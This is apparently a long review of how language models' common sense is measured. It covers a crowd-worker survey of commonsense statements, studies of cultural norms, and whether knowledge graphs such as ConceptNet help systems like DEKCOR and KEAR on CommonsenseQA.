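| People writing about a given topic | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1" |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone" |
| ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects | 697 | "If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max" |
| US political campaign emails | 668 | "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change" |
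| People completing a short sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat" |
| ConceptNet | 581 | "A ball is round" |
| News media | 290 | "Children should not be taught to be ashamed of their own skin color" |

The majority view of a statement is "agree" if at least half of its raters agreed with it, and "disagree" otherwise. Each person then gets three scores:

- **Consensus** is the share of statements on which the person's own view matches the majority view.
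- **Awareness** is the share of statements on which the person correctly predicts the majority view.
- **The individual score** is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness).

The geometric mean penalises an imbalance. Someone with 100% consensus and 64% awareness scores 80%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 82%.

One statement was "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Of its 21 raters, 12 agreed, so the majority view is "agree". Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness. The majority could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the share of the whole population that agrees runs from 37% to 76%. Another group of raters might have reversed both scores.

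The models answered the same two questions about every statement, in separate chats so that one answer could not influence the other. When Nguyen and colleagues compared a model with a person, they used only the 50 statements that person had rated. This is a fairer comparison than most published human baselines allow.

### How did the models score against individual people?

The median person scored 79.4%, and the models averaged 71.9%. The best model, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of the participants. The table shows some of the models and, where Nguyen and colleagues list it, their accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test built from elementary science facts.

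| Test taker | Consensus | Awareness | Individual score | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% | – |
| Median person | – | – | 79.4% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% | – |
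| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 73.2% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 63.4% |

Mixtral outscored 64.5% of people, and the remaining third probably did better mostly by luck. A score based on 50 yes-or-no answers typically varies by about 5 points by chance. Even if everyone had the same underlying score of 79.4%, a model with Mixtral's score would outscore only about two-thirds of them. People do differ, and Whiting and Watts found that those who are better at reading other people's emotions tend to score higher. But the survey asked each person too few questions to show how large the real differences are.

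The three models from Krause and Stolzenburg's questionnaire study all score below the median person on the statements, and they rank in a different order than they did on the questionnaire. Llama 3 outscored people by 20 points on the questionnaire but scores lower than GPT-3.5 on the statements.

Nguyen and colleagues were surprised that small open models did as well as the leading commercial ones. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, scored 80.4%, almost 5 points more than GPT-5. Within a family of models, though, a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points (95% interval 3.4 to 13.4).

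The small models may have scored well partly because they tend to answer "yes". Llama 2 13B scored 46.5% and the smallest Flan-T5 model 34.2%, both worse than answering at random, most likely because people agreed with most of the statements and these two models rejected most of them. If so, a program that always answered "yes" would score well without any common sense, and a model that looked hard for exceptions would score badly. Reporting that program's score alongside the others would show how much of each model's result comes from a tendency to answer "yes".

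### Does the score agree with other benchmarks?

Nguyen and colleagues found no significant relationship between the individual score and accuracy on OpenBookQA. GPT-4o, for example, scored 96.6% on OpenBookQA, above the published human score of 91.7%, but did worse than the median person on the statements. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that passing such benchmarks has created an illusion of success.

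This evidence is weaker than it sounds, and the two tests could well be moderately related. The published scores of the 22 models tested on both have a correlation of about 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. Two of the models, Falcon-7B and OLMo-7B, also scored around the chance level of 25% on OpenBookQA but 66% and 73% on the statements. They may have been unable to answer by letter, as Falcon-7B apparently was on Cosmos QA.

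The individual score was not clearly correlated with users' preferences either. Across 24 models, its correlation with results on LMArena, a website where users pick the better of two unnamed models' answers, was 0.22 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.57).

A weak relationship between OpenBookQA scores and agreement with people in the statement survey would be unsurprising, because OpenBookQA tests whether a model can pick the true option, while the survey records what American crowd workers believe. Almost two thirds of the survey's statements are opinions, and a model can know a great deal about magnets and photosynthesis without sharing the majority's opinion of a campaign slogan.

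### Can a model stand in for a whole population?

Researchers have begun to use LLMs in place of survey participants, asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as those of a simulated population. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such a population would consider the same statements common sense as people do. They used a separate score that rates each statement, rather than each person or model.

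Let d be the share of people who agree with a statement. Its consensus is

c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

so it is 0% when people split evenly and 100% when they all agree or all disagree. Its awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. The statement score is √(c × a).

Of 22 people shown the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country," 19 (86%) agreed, which gives a consensus of 2 × (0.864 − 0.5) = 73%. Of the same 22 people, 21 (95%) correctly predicted that the majority would agree, so the statement score is √(0.73 × 0.95) = 83%. In GPT-3.5's simulated population, 95% agreed with the statement, for a consensus of 90%, but only 40% expected others to agree, so the score is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 60%. GPT-3.5 scored lower than people, despite its higher rate of agreement, because it misjudged what others think.

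Across all 4,407 statements, the statement scores of Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.41 to 0.43. Newer models from the same company sometimes did worse. For OpenAI's models, the correlation fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. Even Flan-T5-XXL, which had the smallest errors, was off by 21 points per statement on average.

For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves, whose statement scores had a correlation of 0.60. People agree only moderately on what is common sense, so no model could be expected to reach 1. However, 0.60 is too low a yardstick. Each half supplied only about 12 ratings per statement, while the researchers compared the models with the full set of about 23. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation between two groups of the full size:

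(2 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

By this estimate, the best model's 0.43 falls further short of what a second group of people would achieve than the published comparison suggests.

Much of the shortfall may come from how models express uncertainty. Developers train chat models to prefer one good answer, which pushes the probability of "yes" close to 0 or 100%. A simulated population then looks almost unanimous about statements that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues used the models' default settings and acknowledge that other settings might match human opinion better. They also assume that a model's confidence in a statement corresponds to the share of people who believe it, which they call an empirical observation without a theoretical basis.

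The simulated populations still shared some broad tendencies with people. Facts had a statement score 9.4 points higher than opinions among human participants and 6.2 points higher in Falcon-180B's population. Unlike people, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 rated figures of speech, such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth", as more commonsensical than plain sentences.

### How much do the objections matter?

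The majority view comes from people's votes alone, so each participant's vote counts towards the standard they are scored against, while a model's does not. When Nguyen and colleagues included each model's vote, scores rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed. Only one more model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, rose above the median person's 79.4%.

Because common sense is defined by majority opinion, a model also loses points when it is right and most people are wrong, or when it declines to take sides. The survey includes statements such as "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose", and half of the participants were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans. Some models avoided such questions with phrases like "As an AI model". Nguyen and colleagues discarded these replies and used the remaining probability on "yes" and "no", which may be a poor guide to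 what the model would answer if it had to choose.

Consensus is the more doubtful half of a model's score. It makes sense to expect a person to share their community's beliefs, but a useful assistant mainly needs to know what those beliefs are, which is closer to awareness. GPT-5's awareness is almost 8 points higher than its consensus, and GPT-4o's is 5 points higher, so their low individual scores come more from disagreeing with people than from misjudging what people believe.

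Some of that disagreement concerns how literally to read a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues let GPT-4o explain its answers to "People open a window when they feel hot." In some samples it said yes because many people do this, and in others it said no because some people use a fan or air conditioning instead. Both explanations show the same knowledge of windows and heat, but only one matches the likely majority view.

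Instructions can change how a model responds to such sentences. In another test, the researchers told three models that they were independent participants in a survey of commonsense beliefs and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear.

| Model | Usual prompt | Told that it is a survey participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 80.6% | 82.1% |
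| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 81.3% |

GPT-4o rose from 4 points below the median person to 2 points above, while GPT-3.5 lost 13 points. Nguyen and colleagues argue from this test that the models were already answering for themselves and not trying to please the user. These changes also mean that the count of 25 models below the median depends on the prompt, and that the right prompt may differ between models.

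Another complaint is that aphorisms and slogans have little to do with everyday inference, the kind that Cosmos QA tests. Aphorisms make up 16% of the statements, and campaign emails and news another 22%. The researchers agree that the collection does not represent all of common sense and that it mostly lacks inferences about what other people think or feel. But removing the aphorisms would not help the newer models. GPT-5 scored 76.1% on figures of speech and 75.6% on literal statements, and it did slightly worse on everyday statements (74.7%) than on abstract ones (77.3%). Mixtral-8x22B did better on literal statements (83.3%) than on figures of speech (78.5%), as one would expect.

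It remains unclear whether models trail people on plain facts. Almost all models did better on facts than on opinions, but people may have too. The paper's breakdown by type of statement gives a human median of 70.1% for all statements. That matches the median score for a statement, not the median person's score of 79.4%, so the breakdown's human figures can't be compared with the models' individual scores.

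The participants were nearly all Americans on one crowd-work site, with an average age of 44, and about 62% had at least a four-year degree. Nguyen and colleagues write that "humans" in their paper means this group, and that they do not know how GPT-4o would rank among, for example, American college students. They respond that their method works with any population and any set of statements because it needs no gold answers. Cao and Kim (2024), two students who worked on the survey website, describe extending the site to ten languages and list experiments in different world regions as future work.

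Most of the tested models date from 2022 to mid-2024. The only recent one is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the researchers told it to answer without explanation or reasoning, which may have lowered its score. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. Newer models would not necessarily do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then fell with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

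### Do models know what other cultures take for granted?

If common sense is what a community shares, a model used around the world needs to know more than one version of it. Most early commonsense tests could not measure this because, according to *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), they were mostly in English and reflected universal or Western perspectives.

The best recent evidence comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated, from −2.5 to 2.5, how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in each of ten situations (for example, laughing at a funeral). They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. They then compared how much the estimates and the survey ratings varied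 between societies, and checked whether the models correctly identified which societies were stricter.

| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the measured variation | Average correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models understated the differences between societies, and their answers correlated only weakly with how strict each society was about a given behaviour. Survey error explains little of this, because the correlations rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40 after Eriksson and colleagues corrected for chance variation in both the survey and the models' answers.

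The models predicted where people accept kissing and flirting much better than where they accept talking or reading a newspaper. Their accuracy rose with how often survey participants described a behaviour as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind. A country's rules about reading a newspaper at the table may be so ordinary to its residents that they rarely mention them in writing.

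Asking in the local language helped slightly. In a test on 16 societies, it raised the average correlations by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still underestimated the differences between societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the measured difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave when asked about the United States, or second closest in one case. But in the actual survey, the United States was only between the 4th and 24th closest match to those ratings among the 90 societies. The models seem to default to their own picture of American norms.

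Eriksson and colleagues compared the models with each society's own ratings, not with outsiders' guesses, so these results do not show that models know less about foreign norms than people do. Few people could say how Algerians and Saudis differ on laughing in public. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study in which LLMs estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most participants did. The below-median scores in the statement survey seem to conflict with this, but the tasks differ. Estimating an average rating requires only knowing what people think, while half of the individual score in the survey depends on agreeing with them.

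*Global PIQA* (2025) found that everyday knowledge is still a weakness of LLMs in many languages and cultures, which is consistent with the norm survey. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote its commonsense questions by hand, in over 100 languages. In the part of the test written separately for each language, more than half of the questions refer to local foods, customs or traditions.

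Even people in one country can disagree too much about common sense for a single answer key to suit them all. *Common to Whom?* (2026) collected answers in five regions of India to 515 questions about everyday subjects, from festivals to communication. People from the same region reached a consensus in 1,630 of the 2,575 combinations of region and question, or about 63%. The questions deliberately cover customs that vary, and questions about physical facts would produce more agreement. But on questions like these, a test that accepts only one answer would mark many people's answers about their own everyday lives as wrong.

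## Does common sense need an explicit knowledge base?

Language models can match the published human score on CommonsenseQA without looking facts up in a knowledge base. The first system to pass that score, in 2021, relied on facts it looked up, but by 2026 a model did about as well without looking anything up. Such models still rely on a great deal of knowledge, which they absorb from text in a form that people can't easily read or correct. An explicit knowledge base may therefore still help people check a model's answers.

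Krause and Stolzenburg assume that an LLM can reason much as people do without logical formulas or an explicit ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. Their results fit this assumption, since GPT-3.5, Gemma and Llama 3 answered without a knowledge base. But they did not also test the models with one, so they could not measure what it would add.

### How did researchers try to write common sense down?

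John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was the first to outline how a program could represent everyday knowledge in predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The program could derive new facts from old ones, and a person could follow every step. But a rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings, and each exception needs its own definition. Krause and Stolzenburg note that the approach requires many such exceptions and definitions.

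Cyc is the best-known attempt to build a commonsense knowledge base by hand. Lenat and his staff began writing its facts and rules in a logical language in the 1980s. ConceptNet is looser and easier to extend. It stores facts as triples, such as (bird, CapableOf, fly), and members of the public supplied many of them. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that it has more than 8 million concepts and 34 kinds of relation. The bird triple doesn't specify which birds can fly or when, so a program can't safely treat it as a logical rule.

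Some researchers tried to combine the two traditions. *Using ConceptNet to Teach Common Sense to an Automated Theorem Prover* (2019) describes CoRg, a system that combines a theorem prover, several knowledge bases and machine learning. Stolzenburg co-wrote a paper on the same combination that year. Krause and Stolzenburg report that one such attempt scored little better than the baseline, so their preference for LLMs comes partly from experience with the alternative.

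Some philosophers, including Wittgenstein, held that nobody can formalise commonsense knowledge. Benchmark scores can't settle whether they were right, because a model may succeed without formal rules even if someone could, in principle, write those rules down.

### How does a program add a knowledge base to a language model?

DEKCOR, a system that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, built for CommonsenseQA, shows the usual method. It handles each answer option separately, in four steps:

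1. It identifies one concept in the question and one in the option. In the river question, these are "river" and, for one of the options, "bridge".
2. It looks for a ConceptNet fact that links the two concepts. If there is none, it picks a fact about the option alone.
3. It looks up both concepts in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, and takes the first definition of each. "Taking notes" has no entry, so DEKCOR uses "take notes".
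4. It joins the question, the option, the definitions and the fact into one text and gives it to ALBERT, a language model, which returns a score for the option.

DEKCOR then chooses the option with the highest score. When it has to pick a fact about the option alone, it ranks the candidates by

s = w × N / N_r

Here w is the weight that ConceptNet attaches to the fact, N is the number of facts found for the option, and N_r is the number of those with the same relation. The formula favours rarer relations. Suppose an option has 20 facts, each with weight 1, ten giving locations and two giving abilities. A location scores 20/10 = 2 and an ability scores 20/2 = 10, so DEKCOR picks an ability.

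The model thus receives information from the knowledge base as a few extra lines of text. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT on practice questions in this form so it could learn how much to rely on the added text. One question asked which option is not a quirk of bats. Without definitions, the model chose "eating bugs". With a definition of bats as flying mammals, many of which eat insects, it correctly chose "laying eggs".

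### How much did the added knowledge help?

DEKCOR scored 80.7% on CommonsenseQA's official test as a single model and 83.3% when seven models voted. A year later, *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a successor, KEAR, which adds solved questions as a third source. KEAR uses a keyword search to find similar questions in the practice sets of CommonsenseQA and 16 other benchmarks, including Cosmos QA, and gives them to the model with their correct answers.

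Both papers measured what happens without the added knowledge, using CommonsenseQA's 1,221 development questions.

| System and base model | Nothing added | ConceptNet fact only | Definitions only | Solved questions only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEKCOR, ALBERT | 78.9% | 82.0% | 80.3% | – | 84.7% |
| KEAR, ELECTRA-large | 82.1% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| KEAR, DeBERTa-xxlarge | 83.8% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
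| KEAR, DeBERTaV3-large | 84.6% | 86.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 91.2% |

Removing all the added knowledge lowered DEKCOR's score by 5.8 points and the KEAR models' scores by about 7. These drops are too large to be chance, and a much larger model could not make up for them at the time. Fine-tuned GPT-3 scored only 73.0%, although it has 175 billion parameters and DeBERTaV3-large has 418 million.

KEAR became known for passing the human score on the official test, with 89.4% against 88.9%. The difference is about six of the 1,140 test questions, and the human score could be off by 6 points either way, so the result is a tie. KEAR's score also came from a vote of 39 models, while a single KEAR model scored 86.1% on the test. The 91.2% in the table is higher because it comes from the development questions, which the researchers also used to choose their settings.

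KEAR sometimes looks up answers to similar questions rather than general knowledge. For the question "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?", the search found the solved question "What do dogs like to eat?" with the answer "bones", and the correct option was "bone". The people who took Talmor and colleagues' test had no such collection of solved questions to search.

### Did CommonsenseQA favour systems that use ConceptNet?

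Retrieving facts from ConceptNet probably helped models on CommonsenseQA, because Talmor and colleagues built its questions from ConceptNet links. But the links don't directly give the answer. One question asks where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. "Waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" all have the same relation to "river" in ConceptNet, so the retrieved fact can't single out "bridge" as the answer.

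But the worker invents one of the five options, and ConceptNet often has no link between it and the question's concept. Both examples that Xu and colleagues print for KEAR fit this pattern. One question asks what has a surface with many sides, and ConceptNet links "surface" to "tetrahedron", "object", "geometry problem" and "lake", but not to "triangle". In the dog question, it links "dog" to every option except "salad". Xu and colleagues explain that the graph rules out salad because dogs do not desire it. The missing link may equally indicate that the worker made up the option, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of such questions could learn that unlinked options are rarely correct.

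Spotting one wrong option would raise accuracy about as much as the ConceptNet facts did. When Song and Park deleted a wrong option from each CommonsenseQA question, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The ConceptNet fact alone raised the accuracy of the four models in the table by 2.1 to 3.1 points. Neither the DEKCOR nor the KEAR paper tested whether the facts help in this way on CommonsenseQA, but Xu and colleagues tested DEKCOR with and without the ConceptNet fact on OpenBookQA, a science test that does not come from ConceptNet. Accuracy was 80.0% in both cases, while the definitions added 1.8 points. With only 500 questions, a small benefit from the ConceptNet fact could have gone unnoticed.

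Other systems process ConceptNet with a graph neural network, a program that passes numbers along the links between concepts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked in *GNN is a Counter?* whether such networks reason about the facts. They tested on CommonsenseQA questions that researchers hold back from the training data because the official test answers are secret. RoBERTa scored 68.7% without a graph and 73.4% with QA-GNN, a complex network with 2.8 million adjustable values.

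Wang and colleagues then built a counter with about 3,000 adjustable values. It adds up the links, weighted by type, regardless of which concepts they connect. It scored 74.5%. They conclude that the elaborate networks may do little more than count. Counting links is also enough to detect an answer option that has none. But the counter also raised RoBERTa's score on OpenBookQA from 64.8% to 70.3%, so such modules can help on benchmarks other than CommonsenseQA.

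*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives reason to doubt that this kind of benefit comes from the facts. The researchers trained two graph-based systems on top of BERT, froze them, and then corrupted ConceptNet. The table shows one of the two, MHGRN.

| What the system received | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
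| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| ConceptNet with relations swapped at random | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to preserve accuracy | 55.5% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the system kept almost all of its advantage after losing nearly every fact, so the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps the extra trained network. On CommonsenseQA, scrambling or deleting the facts erased the gain. The facts seem to matter most on this benchmark, which people built from them, but about half the gain remained when a program replaced the relations with ones that make little sense to a person.

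Cosmos QA draws its questions from blog stories rather than ConceptNet, and UNICORN reached its 91.8% there without consulting a knowledge base. UNICORN's training on five other benchmarks resembles KEAR's use of solved questions more than KEAR's use of ConceptNet facts. A graph of general facts may also help less when the question comes with a passage.

### What does a model know without looking anything up?

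Bian and colleagues tested in 2023 whether ChatGPT has the knowledge that commonsense questions require and whether it can pick out what is relevant. They asked it to list the knowledge needed for 20 questions from each benchmark, about half of which it had answered correctly, and it listed 855 items in total. Across all the benchmarks, its lists covered 84% of the necessary knowledge, but only 56% of the items were relevant. For example, one question asks whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. ChatGPT's five items included how to tie a rubber band, which doesn't help to choose between the options because both involve it. Annotators accepted two of the five items and added that cans are hard while bags are soft, and that people like soft pillows.

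The researchers then asked ChatGPT about each item separately, for example what an outdoor pillow is, and judged 775 of its descriptions. On average, 83% were correct, with 96% for ARC and 92% for CommonsenseQA but only 55% for Social IQa. ChatGPT could also describe the relevant knowledge correctly and still answer the question wrongly. On MC-TACO, the test about time, 86% of its descriptions were correct, but it got only 52% of the questions right.

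ChatGPT did not consistently do better when it read its own descriptions before answering again. Across all 11 benchmarks, 28 of 99 wrong answers became right and 24 of 121 right answers became wrong. Those rates would lower the score on an ordinary test, where most answers start out right. Some answers might have changed by chance.

Explanations written by people worked better. Bian and colleagues took them from two published collections for CommonsenseQA, one of which corrected 4 of 10 wrong answers and the other 8 of 10. The explanations were written for the gold answers, so they may have hinted at the answer as well as supplying facts. They still sometimes failed. One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its shape. The explanation stated that air can't stay in an object with a hole, but ChatGPT mishandled the "not" and chose "punctured"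 instead of "full of air".

These results suggest that ChatGPT's main weakness in 2023 was selecting and applying knowledge, except on social questions, where the knowledge itself was often wrong. A larger store of knowledge would have done little to help it select and apply what it knew. Stronger models have since replaced the 2023 version, so its error rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

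### Do knowledge graphs still help newer models?

In *What Survives a Loop?*, Peng and Decker (2026) used a knowledge graph to train models instead of looking facts up during the test. They turned facts into five-option practice questions. For example, (bird, CapableOf, fly) becomes a question about what a bird can do, with "fly" as the answer and four wrong options taken from other facts with the same relation. They then trained the models on CommonsenseQA's own questions and tested them without the graph.

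All 14 models in the experiment scored higher with the extra practice. The median gain was about 3 points. GPT-2 gained the most, rising from 31.8% to 49.8%, and two models gained less than half a point. When the models read definitions and example sentences instead, only 10 of the 14 improved. This fits Bian and colleagues' finding that having knowledge is different from using it to choose an answer.

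However, the practice questions closely resemble CommonsenseQA's own and cover concepts that appear in the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The models were also small and weak, with a best score of 63.9%, and an LLM that already scores 85% may have less to gain.

Results are mixed for larger models that receive graph facts along with the question. *Question-Aware Knowledge Graph Prompting for Enhancing Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant gains from adding ConceptNet to Flan-T5 and Llama 2 on OpenBookQA and on RiddleSense, a set of riddles. In the same experiments, Llama 2 sometimes scored lower with a competing method of adding the graph than with no graph.

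Graph facts help much more when the question asks for something recorded in the graph. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models on such questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, supplying the facts raised the score by 0.81 when the answer was one link away. At four links, the gain was 0.15 and not significant. The instructions may account for some of the gain, because a strict prompt lowered the score without facts to 0.02. Most everyday questions do not ask for one recorded fact, so the large gain probably does not carry over to CommonsenseQA.

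*Zero-Shot Commonsense Validation and Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Alfugaha and AL-Smadi, 2025) compared newer LLMs with the best entries in a 2020 competition that used ComVE, the benchmark of sensible and senseless sentences. Programs had to find the sentence that makes no sense, such as one about putting an elephant into a fridge, and then choose the reason it makes no sense.

| Test taker | Uses ConceptNet | Finding the senseless sentence | Choosing the reason |
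|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| CN-HIT-IT.NLP (2020) | Yes | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| ECNU-SenseMaker (2020) | Yes | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Solomon (2020) | No | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 98.4% | 93.4% |

Llama 3 beat both ConceptNet systems at picking out the sentence that made no sense, but did worse than both at choosing the reason. Besides using the graph, those 2020 systems had trained on the competition's questions, which Llama 3 had not. Solomon, which also trained on those questions but used no outside knowledge, finished within about a point of the ConceptNet systems. Some of Llama 3's mistakes are debatable. Asked why it makes no sense that there are four years in each season, it answered that a season is shorter than a year. The answer marked correct was that a year can be divided into four seasons.

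*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) tests a different way of adding structure, by grouping words with related meanings during training. This improved accuracy on the science tests ARC and OpenBookQA but not on the study's commonsense tests, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The paper's explanation is that science questions depend more on explicit facts and vocabulary.

None of these experiments tested one of the strongest models of 2026 on the same commonsense questions with and without ConceptNet. Such a model might still gain a little from ConceptNet, but the disputed gold answers in CommonsenseQA would make a small gain hard to detect on that benchmark.

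### What does "without explicit knowledge" mean?

The evidence supports the claim that models can do without explicit knowledge, if that means they can reach a high score without an external knowledge store. SII-Decision-27B scored 91.0% on 200 CommonsenseQA questions in 2026 without looking anything up, about the same as KEAR's best single model scored on the development questions. It has about 65 times as many parameters as that model, so size and better training seem to have made up for the lack of a store. Written knowledge may still have played a part, because a large model's training text may include dictionaries, textbooks or ConceptNet itself.

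If the claim means that the model contains no knowledge, it is wrong. ChatGPT could not have described the relevant facts correctly 83% of the time without having learned them in some form. Krause and Stolzenburg write that LLMs contain no explicit semantic knowledge or logical rules, but they credit implicit knowledge for the models' explanations. Accuracy scores can't show whether that implicit knowledge is organised like facts and rules or is a mass of associations between words. Finding out would take experiments on the model's internal workings.

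High scores are no evidence for a third reading, that explicit stores have no remaining use even for checking or explaining answers. Krause and Stolzenburg themselves allow that formal structures may help people understand an answer afterwards. People can also read and correct a store, and Xu and colleagues point out that a developer can change KEAR's behaviour by adding or deleting entries. *Decker* (2023) presents a program that retrieves facts from a graph and from text and checks them against each other before it judges a commonsense statement. A model that checks its own answer has no second source, so the same error can affect both the answer and the check.

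The usefulness of a knowledge base depends on its contents, though. ConceptNet has so many weak relations that DEKCOR uses only ten kinds. Retrieved facts can also explain a model's decisions poorly. Raman and colleagues asked three people to rate the chains of ConceptNet links that a system had weighted most heavily on 30 CommonsenseQA questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chains averaged 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question and option. The raters agreed only slightly with each other, and they also rated chains for wrong options, which may have lowered the scores.

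Checking an answer is easier than explaining why the model chose it, because a fact can support the answer without being what led the model to it. Someone who doubts DEKCOR's answer about bats, "laying eggs", can read in the dictionary that bats are mammals and often eat insects, even if something else led ALBERT to that answer.
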